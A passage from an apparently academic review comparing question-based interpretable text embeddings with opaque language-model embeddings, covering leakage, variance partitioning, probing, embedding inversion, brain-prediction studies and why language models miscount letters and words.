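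AnglE is both the strongest opaque competitor on similarity and the source of the answers, so the answers can't contain anything about the text that AnglE's vector lacks. The 8.3-point gap on similarity measures how much is lost when AnglE's vector is reduced to answers to the questions. It doesn't measure how well the questions would do without AnglE.

However, the answers can leak information from AnglE's vector that the questions don't ask about. Because the answers are rounded, each one can leak only a little, but thousands of them together can still leak a lot.

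An extreme case shows how. Suppose the questions are meaningless, and the answer to each is "yes" if AnglE's vector falls on one side of a randomly oriented plane through the origin. Two texts whose vectors are separated by an angle θ (in radians) then get the same answer with probability

1 − θ/π

Two texts whose embeddings are 60 degrees apart agree on two thirds of the questions. With 10,000 questions, the observed share of agreements has a standard error of about 0.005, or less than one degree. So 10,000 rounded answers to meaningless questions would reproduce AnglE's similarities almost perfectly, but a person would learn nothing from reading the questions.

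The real answers are much better than that. On texts held out from training, they agree with GPT-4o-mini 96% of the time, though always answering "no" would already give about 88% agreement. When the small networks answer "yes", GPT-4o-mini answers "no" 26% of the time. These errors are unlikely to be random, because texts that lie close together in AnglE's space will tend to get the same wrong answers. This makes the texts look similar for a reason not stated in the questions.

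AnglE also influenced the questions, because Sun and colleagues used its vectors to group similar texts, and GPT-4o-mini wrote questions about each group. Half of the training texts for each question came from the group it was written about. A small network could therefore do fairly well by learning to recognize texts that resemble that group, without learning much about the question itself.

Leakage is probably only part of the explanation. CQG-MBQA beat QA-Emb-style questions by 12 points on similarity, although both lists had roughly 10,000 questions and used the same kind of answering system. If any long list leaked AnglE's information equally well, the two should have scored about the same. CQG-MBQA's questions may cover more useful content, or they may follow AnglE's groups more closely, but this comparison can't show which.

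QA-Emb is less exposed to leakage because its language models read the text and answer each question directly. But its answers aren't strictly binary, since Benara and colleagues averaged over two models and two prompts. Disagreement among the four answers could carry some information about how ambiguous or difficult a passage is. In their faster version, graded answers produced a small average gain, but the effect varied by listener. The correlation rose from 0.132 to 0.142 for one listener, fell from 0.083 to 0.080 for another and stayed the same for the third. The first listener's gain could come from leakage or from finer answers to the same questions.

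### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Ideally, the same language model should supply both the answers and the opaque embedding. Otherwise a gap may only show that one model is stronger than the other. The model should answer by reading the text, not from the embedding used for comparison. If that is impractical for every text, researchers could have it read and answer for a sample and check whether the scores change. They could also rerun the whole system with meaningless questions, as Tapli and colleagues did with images, and see how much of the performance remains.

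Both representations should also be computed from the same stretch of text. Ten words of text is a natural limit for short questions, but a language model's vector may draw on much more. Kolling and colleagues found that the gains from more context levelled off for their word ratings, though LLaMA's vectors might benefit more. One solution is to run the comparison at several text lengths and give the answerer the longer passages too.

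The number of dimensions is harder to settle because it depends on what we want to know. If the aim is to predict well from a small sample, we should compare a short list of questions with an equally small set of embedding dimensions, choosing both using only that sample. If the aim is to find out what the questions miss, we should keep the embedding at full width and use enough training data to fit it, because cutting it to 35 numbers could discard the content we are looking for.

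Finally, researchers should fit both representations in one model. The reviewer in *Open reviews* was surprised that Singh and colleagues hadn't done this and suggested banded ridge regression, which puts a separate penalty on each group of inputs so that a large embedding doesn't dominate a short list of questions. The joint model would measure how much the embedding predicts beyond what the questions do, which could be a lot even if QA-35 beats LLaMA on average.

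## What does an opaque embedding carry that the questions leave out?

Fitting the questions and the embedding in one model measures how large the residual is but doesn't identify what is in it. A residual of ten percentage points could come from word frequencies, an ordinary topic that no question covered, or the answerer's mistakes. Researchers have several ways to tell these apart, but all of them can give misleading results.

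### Subtracting the answers from the embedding

The most direct method removes everything from the embedding that the answers can predict. For each entry of the embedding, we fit a linear regression from the answers and keep only the error. If z is the embedding and w the vector of answers, both measured from their averages, the remainder is

r = z − Bw

where B holds the regression weights, fitted on training texts only. If a readout can still predict the target from r, the embedding holds useful signal that no weighted sum of the answers supplies. We can then compare the texts that get the highest and lowest predictions from r and look for what sets them apart.

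The remainder can contain things that the answers completely determine. Suppose half of all texts include dialogue, half include numbers, the two are independent, and one entry of the embedding is 1 only when a text has both. The two answers determine this entry exactly, but the best weighted sum of them misses by 0.25 on every text, and a third of the entry's variance remains after the subtraction. A readout that could multiply two answers would gain nothing from this remaining variance, even though it looks like new content.

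Wrong answers have a similar effect. If half of all texts include dialogue and the answerer is wrong about a random 10% of all texts, its answers have a correlation of 0.8 with the truth. They then leave 36% (1 − 0.8²) of the variance unexplained in an embedding entry that records dialogue perfectly. We might wrongly conclude that the list lacks a question about dialogue. Repeating the questions on a sample of texts with a better answerer would expose this mistake.

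The share of an embedding's total variance that the answers explain is also a poor guide to prediction. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn recovered the full accuracy of brain prediction from 1–3% of the embedding's dimensions. On podcast recordings, about 20 directions were enough when the researchers chose them for their ability to predict brain activity. They generally needed hundreds when they chose the directions in which the embeddings vary most. So the answers could explain 95% of an embedding's variance and still miss most of what predicts the target.

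### Dividing up the explained variance

Variance partitioning splits a prediction into parts that only one representation supplies and a part that either could supply. It uses R², the share of the target's variance that a readout explains on unseen texts. Suppose R² is 0.30 for the questions, 0.40 for the embedding and 0.45 for both together. Then

- the embedding alone supplies 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15,
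- the questions alone supply 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05, and
- the shared part is 0.30 + 0.40 − 0.45 = 0.25.

The gap here is 0.10, but the residual is 0.15 because the questions also contribute 0.05 that the embedding lacks. The joint model the reviewer wanted would provide these three quantities for the 35-question model and LLaMA.

The shared part can be negative, so these parts are not literal amounts. Suppose an embedding entry is the sum of a useful signal and the text's length, which are independent and have equal variance. The target is the useful signal, and the only question measures length perfectly. The question alone explains none of the target's variance and the embedding alone explains half, but together they explain all of it because the readout can subtract the length. Adding the question to the embedding therefore adds 0.5 to the share of variance explained, and the shared part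 is 0 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

A positive shared part is ambiguous in a different way. If texts about science also use rarer words, we can't tell from the calculation whether the target responds to science or to rare words. When data are scarce, adding an embedding with many dimensions to a short list of questions can lower the score on new texts, which makes the embedding's own contribution look too small.

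### What a language model adds to surprisal

Lepori and colleagues applied the same logic in their brain study but used surprisal as the baseline instead of a list of questions. Eight listeners heard each of the 200 sentences three times in an unusually strong (7-tesla) scanner. The researchers averaged the three responses and kept only the spots in the brain that responded consistently.

The language model represents each token with 2,304 numbers, which the researchers expanded into about 32,000 sparse features. For each spot, they kept the 8,000 features that were individually most related to its response. They then used the lasso, a regression that sets most weights to zero, to choose a small subset, and fitted a ridge regression to the chosen features plus surprisal. They repeated this five times, each time testing on a different fifth of the sentences. Surprisal was always in the final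 model, so any improvement over surprisal alone is the unique contribution of the sparse features.

The sparse features predicted responses about as well as the model's original vectors, although the lasso kept an average of only 18 features per spot in the first analysis. This makes the residual beyond surprisal unusually easy to inspect. The features did not add significantly to surprisal in the middle frontal gyrus or in the spots for hard-to-process sentences, but a small residual may still exist there, because the test compared averages across only eight people.

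Where the features helped, most of the commonly chosen ones are easy to put into words. The researchers examined 160 spots that respond to abstract sentences, 20 in each listener. A feature for informal talk about emotions and relationships raised the predicted response in 144 of them, and a feature for places and scenes lowered it in 156. Other frequent features respond to public figures, possessive pronouns, questions, and failure or destruction. These labels come from reading the passages that activate each feature most strongly, so they may not describe its weaker activations. A question list could still ask about nearly all of these topics.

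The useful features were also broad. The sparse vector lists its features roughly from general to specific, and the first 128 predicted activity in the brain's language regions better than the remaining 30,000 or so combined. But each measured spot averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, which may hide finer distinctions.

Two features that track the number of tokens remained useful even with surprisal in the model. The researchers suggest that these features carry information about form or difficulty beyond average surprisal. This may be partly because surprisal entered the model as an average per token, as an invented example shows:

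- Sentence A has ten words and ten tokens, each with a surprisal of 4 bits. The total is 40 bits and the average is 4.
- Sentence B also has ten words. Nine are single tokens of 4 bits each, and the tenth is a rare word split into four tokens of 12, 2, 1 and 1 bits. The total is 52 bits over 13 tokens, so the average is again 4.

A readout that has only the average can't distinguish these sentences, but one that also has a token count can. If the brain responds to total surprisal per sentence, the token-count features would help even though they carry no separate kind of content. Adding total surprisal to the baseline would test this.

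Lepori and colleagues also compared their model with QA-Emb. They had Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3 8B answer Benara and colleagues' 29 questions about each sentence, averaged three sets of answers, and applied the same selection and regression steps to the average. Their own model predicted the language regions better than QA-Emb, Eng1000 and a set of 1,000 sparse features built from single-word embeddings.

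The gap is real, but the comparison is a fairly weak test of what questions can do. The researchers reused 29 questions from an experiment on podcast stories instead of writing new ones for these sentences, while their own model could choose from 32,000 features for every spot. It's also unclear from the description whether the question-based model received surprisal. If it didn't, some of the advantage comes from surprisal rather than the language model's features. A fairer test would add surprisal to both models and include questions about people, emotions and scenes.

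### Checking a residual against random features

An embedding with thousands of entries can appear to predict brain activity by chance. Brain recordings and stories both change slowly, so many unrelated quantities rise and fall with brain activity for a while, and a large embedding has many chances to include one of them. Lepori and colleagues checked for this by using features from mismatched sentences, which did worse than every set of real features.

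Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, applied a much longer list of controls. The study covers three public datasets of people hearing stories, a podcast or films, two with electrodes inside the skull and one with magnetic sensors outside it. It uses features from eight fairly small language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. The controls included

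- simple nuisance features of the stimulus,
- random vectors of the same width,
- random vectors that change as slowly as the real features,
- real features shifted in time, and
- features from texts with shuffled or reversed context.

Each real result had to beat the nuisance features and the best-performing control available for it.

Each result covers one combination of dataset, model, layer and language-related quantity, and only 67 of 432 passed. One electrode dataset contributed 38, the other 29, and the magnetic recordings none. All 67 concerned how much the meaning or context changes from one moment to the next, rather than surprisal or grammar.

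Before these controls, 5,541 of 11,232 more detailed results (49%) were above zero. A predictor with no information would also score above zero about half the time, yet Jia describes positive prediction as widespread. Averaged over participants, the correlations were tiny (0.006, 0.003 and −0.0001). The real features also did worse than the best control in all three datasets, by 0.04 to 0.07.

Comparing one score with the best of many controls is a harsh test. The best of nine equally good but noisy controls will lie about 1.5 standard deviations above their average, so a useful embedding could lose to it by bad luck. Even if the embedding and all nine controls were useless, the embedding would still come first about 10% of the time, which is not far below the observed 16% (67 of 432). The results overlap too much for a proper significance test, but even the 67 successes look less impressive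 next to that chance rate.

The study also compared the embedding with individual kinds of control, which avoids the disadvantage of comparing it only with the best-performing control. The embedding had no average advantage in four of the five comparisons shown. But correlations this close to zero suggest that the analysis captured very little brain signal, so the result is weak evidence that embeddings carry nothing special. It more strongly supports testing a small residual against a control of equal width and smoothness before interpreting it.

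### Probing for a property and removing it

If we suspect that the residual contains a particular property, such as word rarity, we can train a probe, a small model that predicts the property from the embedding. We can then run the same probe on the answers to the questions to see whether they contain it too. If word rarity is easy to predict from the embedding but hard to predict from the answers, it may be part of what the questions miss.

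A successful probe doesn't show that the embedding represents the property itself. Paris and Finn could predict how loud speech was from a language model's embeddings of the transcript, even though the model had received no audio. Their predictions were more accurate when they used the embedding directions that predict brain activity than when they used those with the most variance. Loudness probably correlates with features of the words, such as emphasis or position in a sentence, and the probe uses those.

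Much of a powerful probe's accuracy can also come from what it learns in training rather than from the embedding. If the vector only identifies each word, for example, a large enough probe could memorise which words are rare. A common check is to train the same probe on arbitrary labels, such as a random category for each word. If it learns those almost as well, its success on the real labels reflects its ability to memorise more than the information in the embedding.

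Even when the property is there, the readout may not use it. To find out, researchers remove the property and measure how much prediction suffers. They can set certain entries to zero, subtract whatever a regression predicts from the property, or project the vectors so that they no longer vary along the property's direction. If s is the score on new data, the loss from removing property m is

Δₘ = s(original) − s(with m removed)

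Jia found that removing a property lowered the score in 2,133 of 2,700 cases in one electrode dataset and in 571 of 648 in the other. The average losses were about 0.095 and 0.097. Because removing almost any property lowered the score, Jia calculated the loss specific to each property by subtracting the average loss caused by removing the others. For example, if removing surprisal lowers the score by 0.095 and removing each of the others lowers it by 0.090 on average, only 0.005 is specific to surprisal. The specific losses fell short of the study's criterion, so they don't identify which property the prediction depends on.

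The average losses are also more than ten times as large as the average correlations in the same datasets. The two averages cover different sets of results, so they aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that some removals disrupt the prediction generally instead of just taking away useful signal.

Removing a property also removes part of anything correlated with it. If we remove word rarity, we lose some information about technical topics, and the prediction may get worse for that reason. The opposite error can occur if we set only a few entries to zero, because other entries may carry the same information and the score then stays the same even though the property matters.

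### Reconstructing the text

Unlike probing and removal, text inversion doesn't require us to name a property in advance, because it is meant to recover the whole text from its embedding. The best-known method is Vec2Text, which Morris and colleagues introduced in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). One model makes a first guess at the text. A second model then receives the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings, and writes a corrected version. The correction step repeats until the guess's embedding is close to the target.

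The original study exactly recovered 92% of 32-token passages from embeddings made by GTR-base, an open model. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) replicated the test with the same trained models and got 94%. Exact recovery depended on correcting the first guesses, none of which was exactly right, although they already shared most of their tokens with the original passages.

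A list of 29 yes/no answers can't come close to this, because it has at most 2²⁹ (about 537 million) different patterns, far fewer than the number of possible sentences. Seputis and colleagues also recovered some content that no sensible question list would cover. From the embeddings of OpenAI's text-embeddings-ada-002 model, they exactly recovered 36% of easy passwords (such as "mafia4"), 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones.

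If we can recover a text from its embedding, we can compute anything about it, including its word count, its surprisal under any language model and the answer to every question. The embedding of a short text would therefore leave out almost nothing for a reader with unlimited computing power. But inversion runs two neural networks many times, whereas a linear readout only computes a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, so successful inversion doesn't show that a linear readout could extract the same information.

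Recovering the exact wording also seems to depend on fine numerical detail in the vector. When Seputis and colleagues rounded the vectors to 8 bits per entry, a word-overlap score for reconstructions of the ArguAna texts fell from 59.1 to 19.0, while retrieval accuracy stayed at 0.281. The inverter had been trained on unrounded vectors, so one trained on rounded vectors might recover more. But retrieval can work just as well when this inverter recovers much less of the wording.

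Failure to recover text is hard to interpret for the same reason. With ada-002 embeddings, Morris and colleagues recovered 60.9% of 32-token passages exactly, but Seputis and colleagues recovered only 4.8%. Seputis and colleagues think the original team used an inverter trained on passages of that length, while their own was trained on passages of up to 128 tokens. If so, most of the difference comes from the inverter. For passages of about 81 tokens, where both teams apparently used the same inverter, exact recovery was about 8% in both studies.

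Successful inversion can overstate what the vector contains, because the inversion model has also learned what people usually write. If a vector only indicates a medical question about diabetes, "What are the symptoms of diabetes?" is a good guess. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried to reconstruct texts of 60 to 80 characters from the embeddings of three models, with at most five rounds of correction. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing, but only 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of code snippets.

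They note that repeated phrasing may have made the health instructions easier to recover. When they had a language model paraphrase general instructions, exact recovery fell from 24.5% to 19.8%, perhaps because the new wording was less predictable. They didn't run the inverter with shuffled or missing embeddings, so the study can't show how much of the recovered text came from the embedding and how much the inverter could have guessed. The exact recovery of hard passwords is better evidence that the embedding carries the wording, since the inverter has little basis for guessing them.

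### What embeddings lose

The trouble with long passages and code suggests that embeddings are incomplete records too. Images allow a more controlled test. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small language model to answer questions about an image using only the image's embedding. This was done for seven embedding models, each tested on 900 questions divided equally among natural images, text in scenes (such as signs) and documents (such as charts and receipts).

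The table shows the best score in each category, out of 100. In the second row, the embedding model received the question along with the image, so it could keep what was relevant. The last row gives the scores of a separate model that saw the full image.

| Source of visual information | Natural images | Text in scenes | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the image alone | 62.67 | 23.67 | 15.19 |
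| Embedding of image and question | 81.67 | 59.37 | 55.64 |
| Full image | 81.67 | 85.60 | 85.63 |

An embedding computed without access to the question supports answers about objects and scenes much better than answers about words and numbers. In one example, the embedding of a basketball photograph let the decoder describe the scene but not read a player's number or the sponsor's name.

Guessing probably exaggerates the difference between categories. More than half of the natural-image questions come from MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions, whereas most questions about text require a specific word or number. If guessing gets half of the natural-image questions right and none of the others, the embedding provides about 40% of the possible improvement over guessing for natural images, 28% for text in scenes and 18% for documents. The order is the same, but the differences are smaller.

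The researchers' controls support the idea that guessing contributes to the score. One embedding model scored 32.92 overall when the decoder received the right embedding, 21.13 with another image's embedding and 20.25 with a vector of zeros, so only about 12 of the 33 points depended on the image.

The decoder may have missed some content. In development tests, a larger decoder raised the score from 34.80 to about 37. On an earlier set of questions, the score rose from 30.68 to 57.01 as the training data grew from 25,000 conversations to the full 738,000, with no sign of levelling off. The scores for image embeddings are therefore lower limits on what the vectors contain. But all the embeddings had the same kind of decoder, and it read words and numbers far better when the question was available during encoding. This suggests that ordinary image embeddings lack much of the detail or store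 it in a form that is hard to extract.

The brain data also contain signal that embeddings don't capture. Lepori and colleagues examined another 160 spots that responded consistently to the sentences but didn't fit the two main response patterns, difficulty and abstractness. A group of 32 responded to content about people. Across all 160, even the best features reached only about 0.1 on a scale where 1 is the best score the noise allows. Some spots may respond to the speaker's voice, which a transcript doesn't contain.

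Questions can therefore carry content that an embedding lacks. An answerer that sees the photograph can say whether a player's shirt has the number 23 on it, even if the embedding has lost the number. In the invented variance example, this kind of content would be part of the 0.05 that only the questions supply. To measure it, we subtract the embedding's score from the joint score:

Perf(questions and opaque together) − Perf(opaque)

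This test is fair only if the answerer works from the original input, as in QA-Emb, rather than from an embedding, as in Sun and colleagues' system.

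## Can language models answer questions about the surface of a text?

"How many times does the letter r appear in 'strawberry'?" is a clear question with one easily checked answer, but language models are well known for getting it wrong. If a question list misses letter counts for this reason, the problem is the model's wrong answers, not any difficulty in asking about letter counts.

When a language model answers questions about a text's surface incorrectly, the residual can look like evidence of a missing question. For surface statistics, we can easily distinguish wrong answers from a missing question by replacing the model's answers with true ones computed by a program and checking whether the residual shrinks.

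### Tokens and letters

Most language models receive text in chunks called tokens rather than letter by letter. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes byte-pair encoding, the method most models use to split text into tokens. This method starts from single bytes (one per English letter) and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a large body of text. For example, "t" and "h" might merge into "th", and later "th" and "e" into "the". After many merges, a common word is usually one token and a rare word several.

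The model receives only an ID number for each token, which it uses to look up a learned vector. If the tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", the model gets two ID numbers, and neither shows which letters its token contains.

Exact counting is still possible in principle. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, gives a short proof. A word is its tokens written one after another, so each occurrence of a letter falls inside exactly one token. If #ₐ(z) is the number of times the letter a occurs in token z, then

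#ₐ(word) = #ₐ(z₁) + #ₐ(z₂) + … + #ₐ(zₙ)

If "strawberry" is split into the tokens "straw" and "berry", a model could count its r's by adding the one in "straw" to the two in "berry". Since the vocabulary is finite, a model could store the count of every letter in every token and add up the entries it needs. With 100,000 tokens and 26 letters, this table would have 2.6 million entries, which is small next to the billions of parameters in a typical model. We can't tell from this argument whether any trained model has learned the table or the addition.

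Models seem to learn a good part of the table. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They put each word in a sentence with no question about spelling and tried to predict its first, last and most frequent letter from the vectors at the word's own tokens. In all 16 models, the probes did better than predictors given only simple facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contains. About 70% of this advantage was already present in the vectors that the model looks up before it does any processing. Some of the probes' success may not reflect general knowledge of spelling, because the test words were new to the probe but their tokens might not have been. For example, a probe trained on one word ending in the token "berry" could predict the last letter of another.

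### Why models miscount letters

*CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) tested seven models on questions about strings of 4 to 10 characters. The models had to reply with only a number, so they couldn't spell the string out first. The strongest of the seven was OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024.

| Task | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Count a given letter | 77% | 89% |
| Count the different letters | 48% | 66% |
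| Find a letter's first position | 44% | 65% |
| Find a letter's last position | 32% | 63% |

The number of tokens in a word barely predicted whether models counted a given letter correctly, with an average correlation of only −0.05. Accuracy correlated more strongly with the true count (−0.31) and word length (−0.21), so models made more mistakes when the letter occurred more often or the word was longer. This suggests that splitting words into tokens isn't the main reason for miscounts, but the evidence is weakened because words this short probably don't vary much in their number of tokens.

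When GPT-4o was asked for a letter's position rather than a count, the best predictor of its errors was the length of the token containing the letter, with correlations of about −0.25. This makes sense because finding a position requires knowing the order of the letters inside a token, which a lookup table of counts doesn't record.

Zheng and colleagues split words into single-letter tokens for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Its accuracy at counting letters rose from 66.5% to 73.5%, so it still got more than a quarter of the counts wrong. The model had not been trained on text split this way, and it might have improved more with such training. But on CUTE, a separate benchmark of spelling and letter manipulation, the same change lowered its score from 68.0 to 52.7. Tokenization probably causes some of these errors, but not most of them.

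Another explanation is that models work out the count and then fail to use it. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

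Datta and colleagues found that linear probes recovered the count from the word's last token more than 80% of the time in most layers, including for words where the model's own answer was wrong. They also converted each layer's vectors into predicted answers. The last layer raised the probability of the model's default answer by about 30% in one Qwen model and 7% in one Llama model. The researchers conclude that the models encode the right count in early layers and suppress it in late ones. They found the same pattern in the larger models and in those tuned to follow instructions, which reached only about 40%.

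Datta and colleagues trained their probes on equal numbers of words for each count, so the 80% figure may partly reflect other properties of the words. When Acharya and colleagues balanced their counting task in a similar way, long words tended to have high counts, because a letter can only occur three times in a fairly long word. Word length alone predicted the right count 44% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the most common answer. Even after they matched the words for length, the number of repeated letters predicted the right count 59% of the time.

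On the original task, probes beat such shortcuts in only 2 of the 16 models. Datta and colleagues trained and tested on different words, which prevents a probe from memorising words but doesn't remove these shortcuts. They also ran no control tasks, so some of their 80% may reflect word length and repeated letters.

Acharya and colleagues then rebuilt the task without the shortcuts. With three worked examples in the prompt, the probes succeeded in 14 of the 16 models, so the models do encode something about the count. However, the probes were only about 10 to 15 points more accurate than the models' own answers, compared with close to 50 points in Datta and colleagues' study. Late suppression may be real but explain much less of the failure than that study suggests.

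Small models don't always score near chance. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B that Datta and colleagues tested got 66.5% in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, and Mistral-7B, another small model, got 72% in Uzan and Pinter's. The tests used different words, prompts and mixtures of right answers. The mixture matters because if most letters in a test occur only once, a model that always answers 1 will score well without counting.

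### Counting words and following spelling rules

Questions about a text are more likely to concern its words than its letters. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven chat models to count the items in lists of 3 to 15, a task close to counting the words in a short sentence. When the items were common English words, accuracy ranged from 30% for OLMo 2-32B to 86% for Qwen 2.5-72B.

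Replacing the words with random strings raised every model's score by 7 to 24 points, even though the strings took about four times as many tokens per item. The strings are also easier to tell apart than ordinary words, so tokenization could still contribute to the difficulty. But the result rules out the simple idea that more tokens make counting harder.

The mistakes followed patterns. In one comparison, Qwen 2.5-32B was right on every list of 10 items but on only 5% of lists of 11. It often replaced an odd number with a nearby even one. When Llama 3.1-70B was wrong, its answer was too low 99% of the time.

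As with letters, a linear probe usually recovered the right count when the model's answer was wrong (85–96% of the time, depending on the model). But the number of common words in a list largely determines the prompt's length, so the probe might partly be detecting the position of the last token.

Consistent errors like these affect yes/no answers less than exact counts. If an answerer is never off by more than one word, it can only get "Does the sentence have more than 20 words?" wrong for sentences of 20 or 21 words. An answerer that always undercounts by two words effectively moves the threshold from 20 to 22, which still separates short sentences from long ones.

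Asking a model for surface information can even make that information easier to extract. Acharya and colleagues couldn't predict a word's length from the vectors at its own tokens any better than from the set of letters it contains. When the prompt asked for the length and included three examples, a probe at the point where the model gives its answer was 38 points more accurate than that baseline. A linear readout might therefore fail to recover word length from an opaque embedding taken from the word's own tokens, even though the same model can provide it in an answer.

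*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) tests newer models that can write out their reasoning before they answer. It uses 58 of the *New York Times*'s Spelling Bee puzzles, in which players form words of at least four letters from a set of seven, and every word must include one particular letter. Scores run from 0 to 1 and combine how many of a model's words were right with how many of the possible words it found. The best scores were 0.76 for GPT-5-mini, 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.34 for Qwen3-32B. Turning on written reasoning raised Claude Haiku's score by 0.29 on average.

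None of the final answers contained a word with a forbidden letter. The models lost most of their points on words they failed to find, such as "data" and "loll", which more than four in five human players found (some using official hints). Answering a yes/no question about a text requires checking the text rather than searching a vocabulary, so this result is encouraging for question lists.

Writing out the steps should help because, as Boman explains, each token that a model generates becomes part of the input for the next step. If the model first spells "s, t, r, a, w" and so on, the letters become separate tokens that later steps can use. Uzan and Pinter point out that their questions translate directly into one-line programs, so a model that can run code doesn't need to do the counting itself.

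None of these studies tested the largest models of 2026, which would probably make few of these mistakes if they could reason or run code. But doing so is often impractical for question-based embeddings. In QA-Emb, the answerer produces a single token per question, and answering 10,000 questions would take much more computation if it wrote a paragraph of reasoning for each. The results for models that answer in one step are therefore the relevant ones for long lists of questions.

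### Sound and rhyme

Boman's proof doesn't apply to sound. "Hate" is spelled like "hat" with an e added, but the e changes how the a is pronounced. A table of sounds for each token would therefore give wrong answers, so a model has to learn pronunciations for whole words or for combinations of tokens. The pronunciation of some words also depends on context, as with "lead" in "lead the way" and "a lead pipe".

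Judging rhyme also requires comparing the sounds of two words from the last stressed vowel onward. Spelling is an unreliable guide, because "though" rhymes with "go" and not with "tough". A model that relied on similar spellings would miss some rhymes and accept some false ones. Tuck and Verma cite Suvarna and colleagues (2024), who found systematic gaps in how language models map spelling to sound.

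Most readers can answer "Do these two lines rhyme?", and a pronouncing dictionary gives a model most of the information it needs to answer, so such mistakes wouldn't show that a question can't cover rhyme.

### Asking about probability

Surprisal seems to be the one surface statistic that a language model should be able to report without counting, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token. We can read these probabilities directly, or describe the text in a prompt and ask the model how likely it is. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares the two methods.

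One example begins "The keys to the cabinet". The direct method measures the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The other method puts the phrase in a prompt that asks "What word is most likely to come next?" and measures the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the answer. If the model could report its own predictions perfectly, the two methods would give the same numbers.

On tests of grammar and plausibility, reading a model's word probabilities usually gave results as good as or better than asking the model directly. The tests covered six models, the largest of which were versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The two methods agreed less as the task and the prompt became less like plain next-word prediction.

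Those models are old and mostly weak by current standards. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) attributes much of the difference to the added difficulty of understanding and answering the prompt, which hinders small models more. Later results fit this explanation. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 models on 1,048 pairs of sentences, usually one grammatical and one not. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters chose the better sentence more reliably when the researchers compared probabilities, and larger models when they were asked.

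Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found an even clearer advantage for asking in some recent models. He tested whether 17 models can tell where emphasis belongs. For example, the natural reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?" is "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR", not "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". Every model gave the better reply a higher probability more often than chance, and for small models, comparing probabilities worked better than asking. But three of the larger Gemma 4 models did much better when asked to choose between the two replies.

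Pasternak suggests that models rarely produce emphasis unprompted, so the capital letters make both sentences improbable and obscure the difference between them. When he replaced the capitals and other normal markers with random symbols, the probability method lost a larger share of its accuracy than the choice method did, as we would expect if his explanation is right.

Asking a strong model may therefore be the best way to find out whether a sentence is grammatical or makes sense, but it doesn't measure surprisal. In Song and colleagues' study, both methods were usually right, but their answers agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In Pasternak's test, the improbability of the capital letters interfered with judging emphasis, but a measure of surprisal should include it. If a brain region responds to surprisal, as some in Lepori and colleagues'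 study appear to, a better judgment about the sentence can't replace the surprisal value. For the same reason, asking a model whether a text is machine-written is a different test from measuring how probable the model finds the text.

The answerer doesn't seem to have special access to its own probabilities either. Song and colleagues tested whether a model's answers match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point, and found no evidence that they do. So asking the answerer about its own probabilities reveals little about them that we couldn't learn by asking a similar model.

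### What wrong answers cost

Questions about meaning are generally easier for models, though not always. Benara and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and the models that answer questions in QA-Emb on 54 yes/no datasets, most of them about what a text means. Average accuracy was fairly high, but it was worst on math research, where it was near chance. The texts in these datasets averaged more than 50 words, and some ran to over 1,000, so they were harder to judge than the ten-word passages in the brain experiment.

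We can calculate what a given error rate does to a feature. Suppose half of all texts have the feature, and the answerer is wrong about a random 20% of them. Code yes as +1 and no as −1 for both the truth and the answer. Their product is +1 when they match, which happens 80% of the time, and −1 otherwise. Both average zero and have a variance of 1, so their correlation is

0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

The share of a feature's variance that a linear readout can recover from the answer is the square of the correlation between the answer and the feature. For an answerer that is right four times out of five, with a correlation of 0.6, that share is only 36%.

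Errors do more harm when a feature is rare. If only 10% of texts have the feature, the same error rate produces a correct yes for 8% of all texts and a false yes for 18%, so most yes answers are wrong. The table shows the share of variance that remains after these errors.

| Wrong answers | Half of texts have the feature | One in ten has it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 61% |
| 10% | 64% | 39% |
| 20% | 36% | 17% |
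| 40% | 4% | 1% |

Even when a question is on the list and a person can understand it perfectly, most of the signal can stay in the residual because the answerer often gets the question wrong. This is a particular risk for surface features. An answerer might be 95% accurate on whether a text mentions food but 60% accurate on whether it contains more than three rare words. The readout would then give the rare-word question a small weight, and we might wrongly conclude that word rarity doesn't matter.

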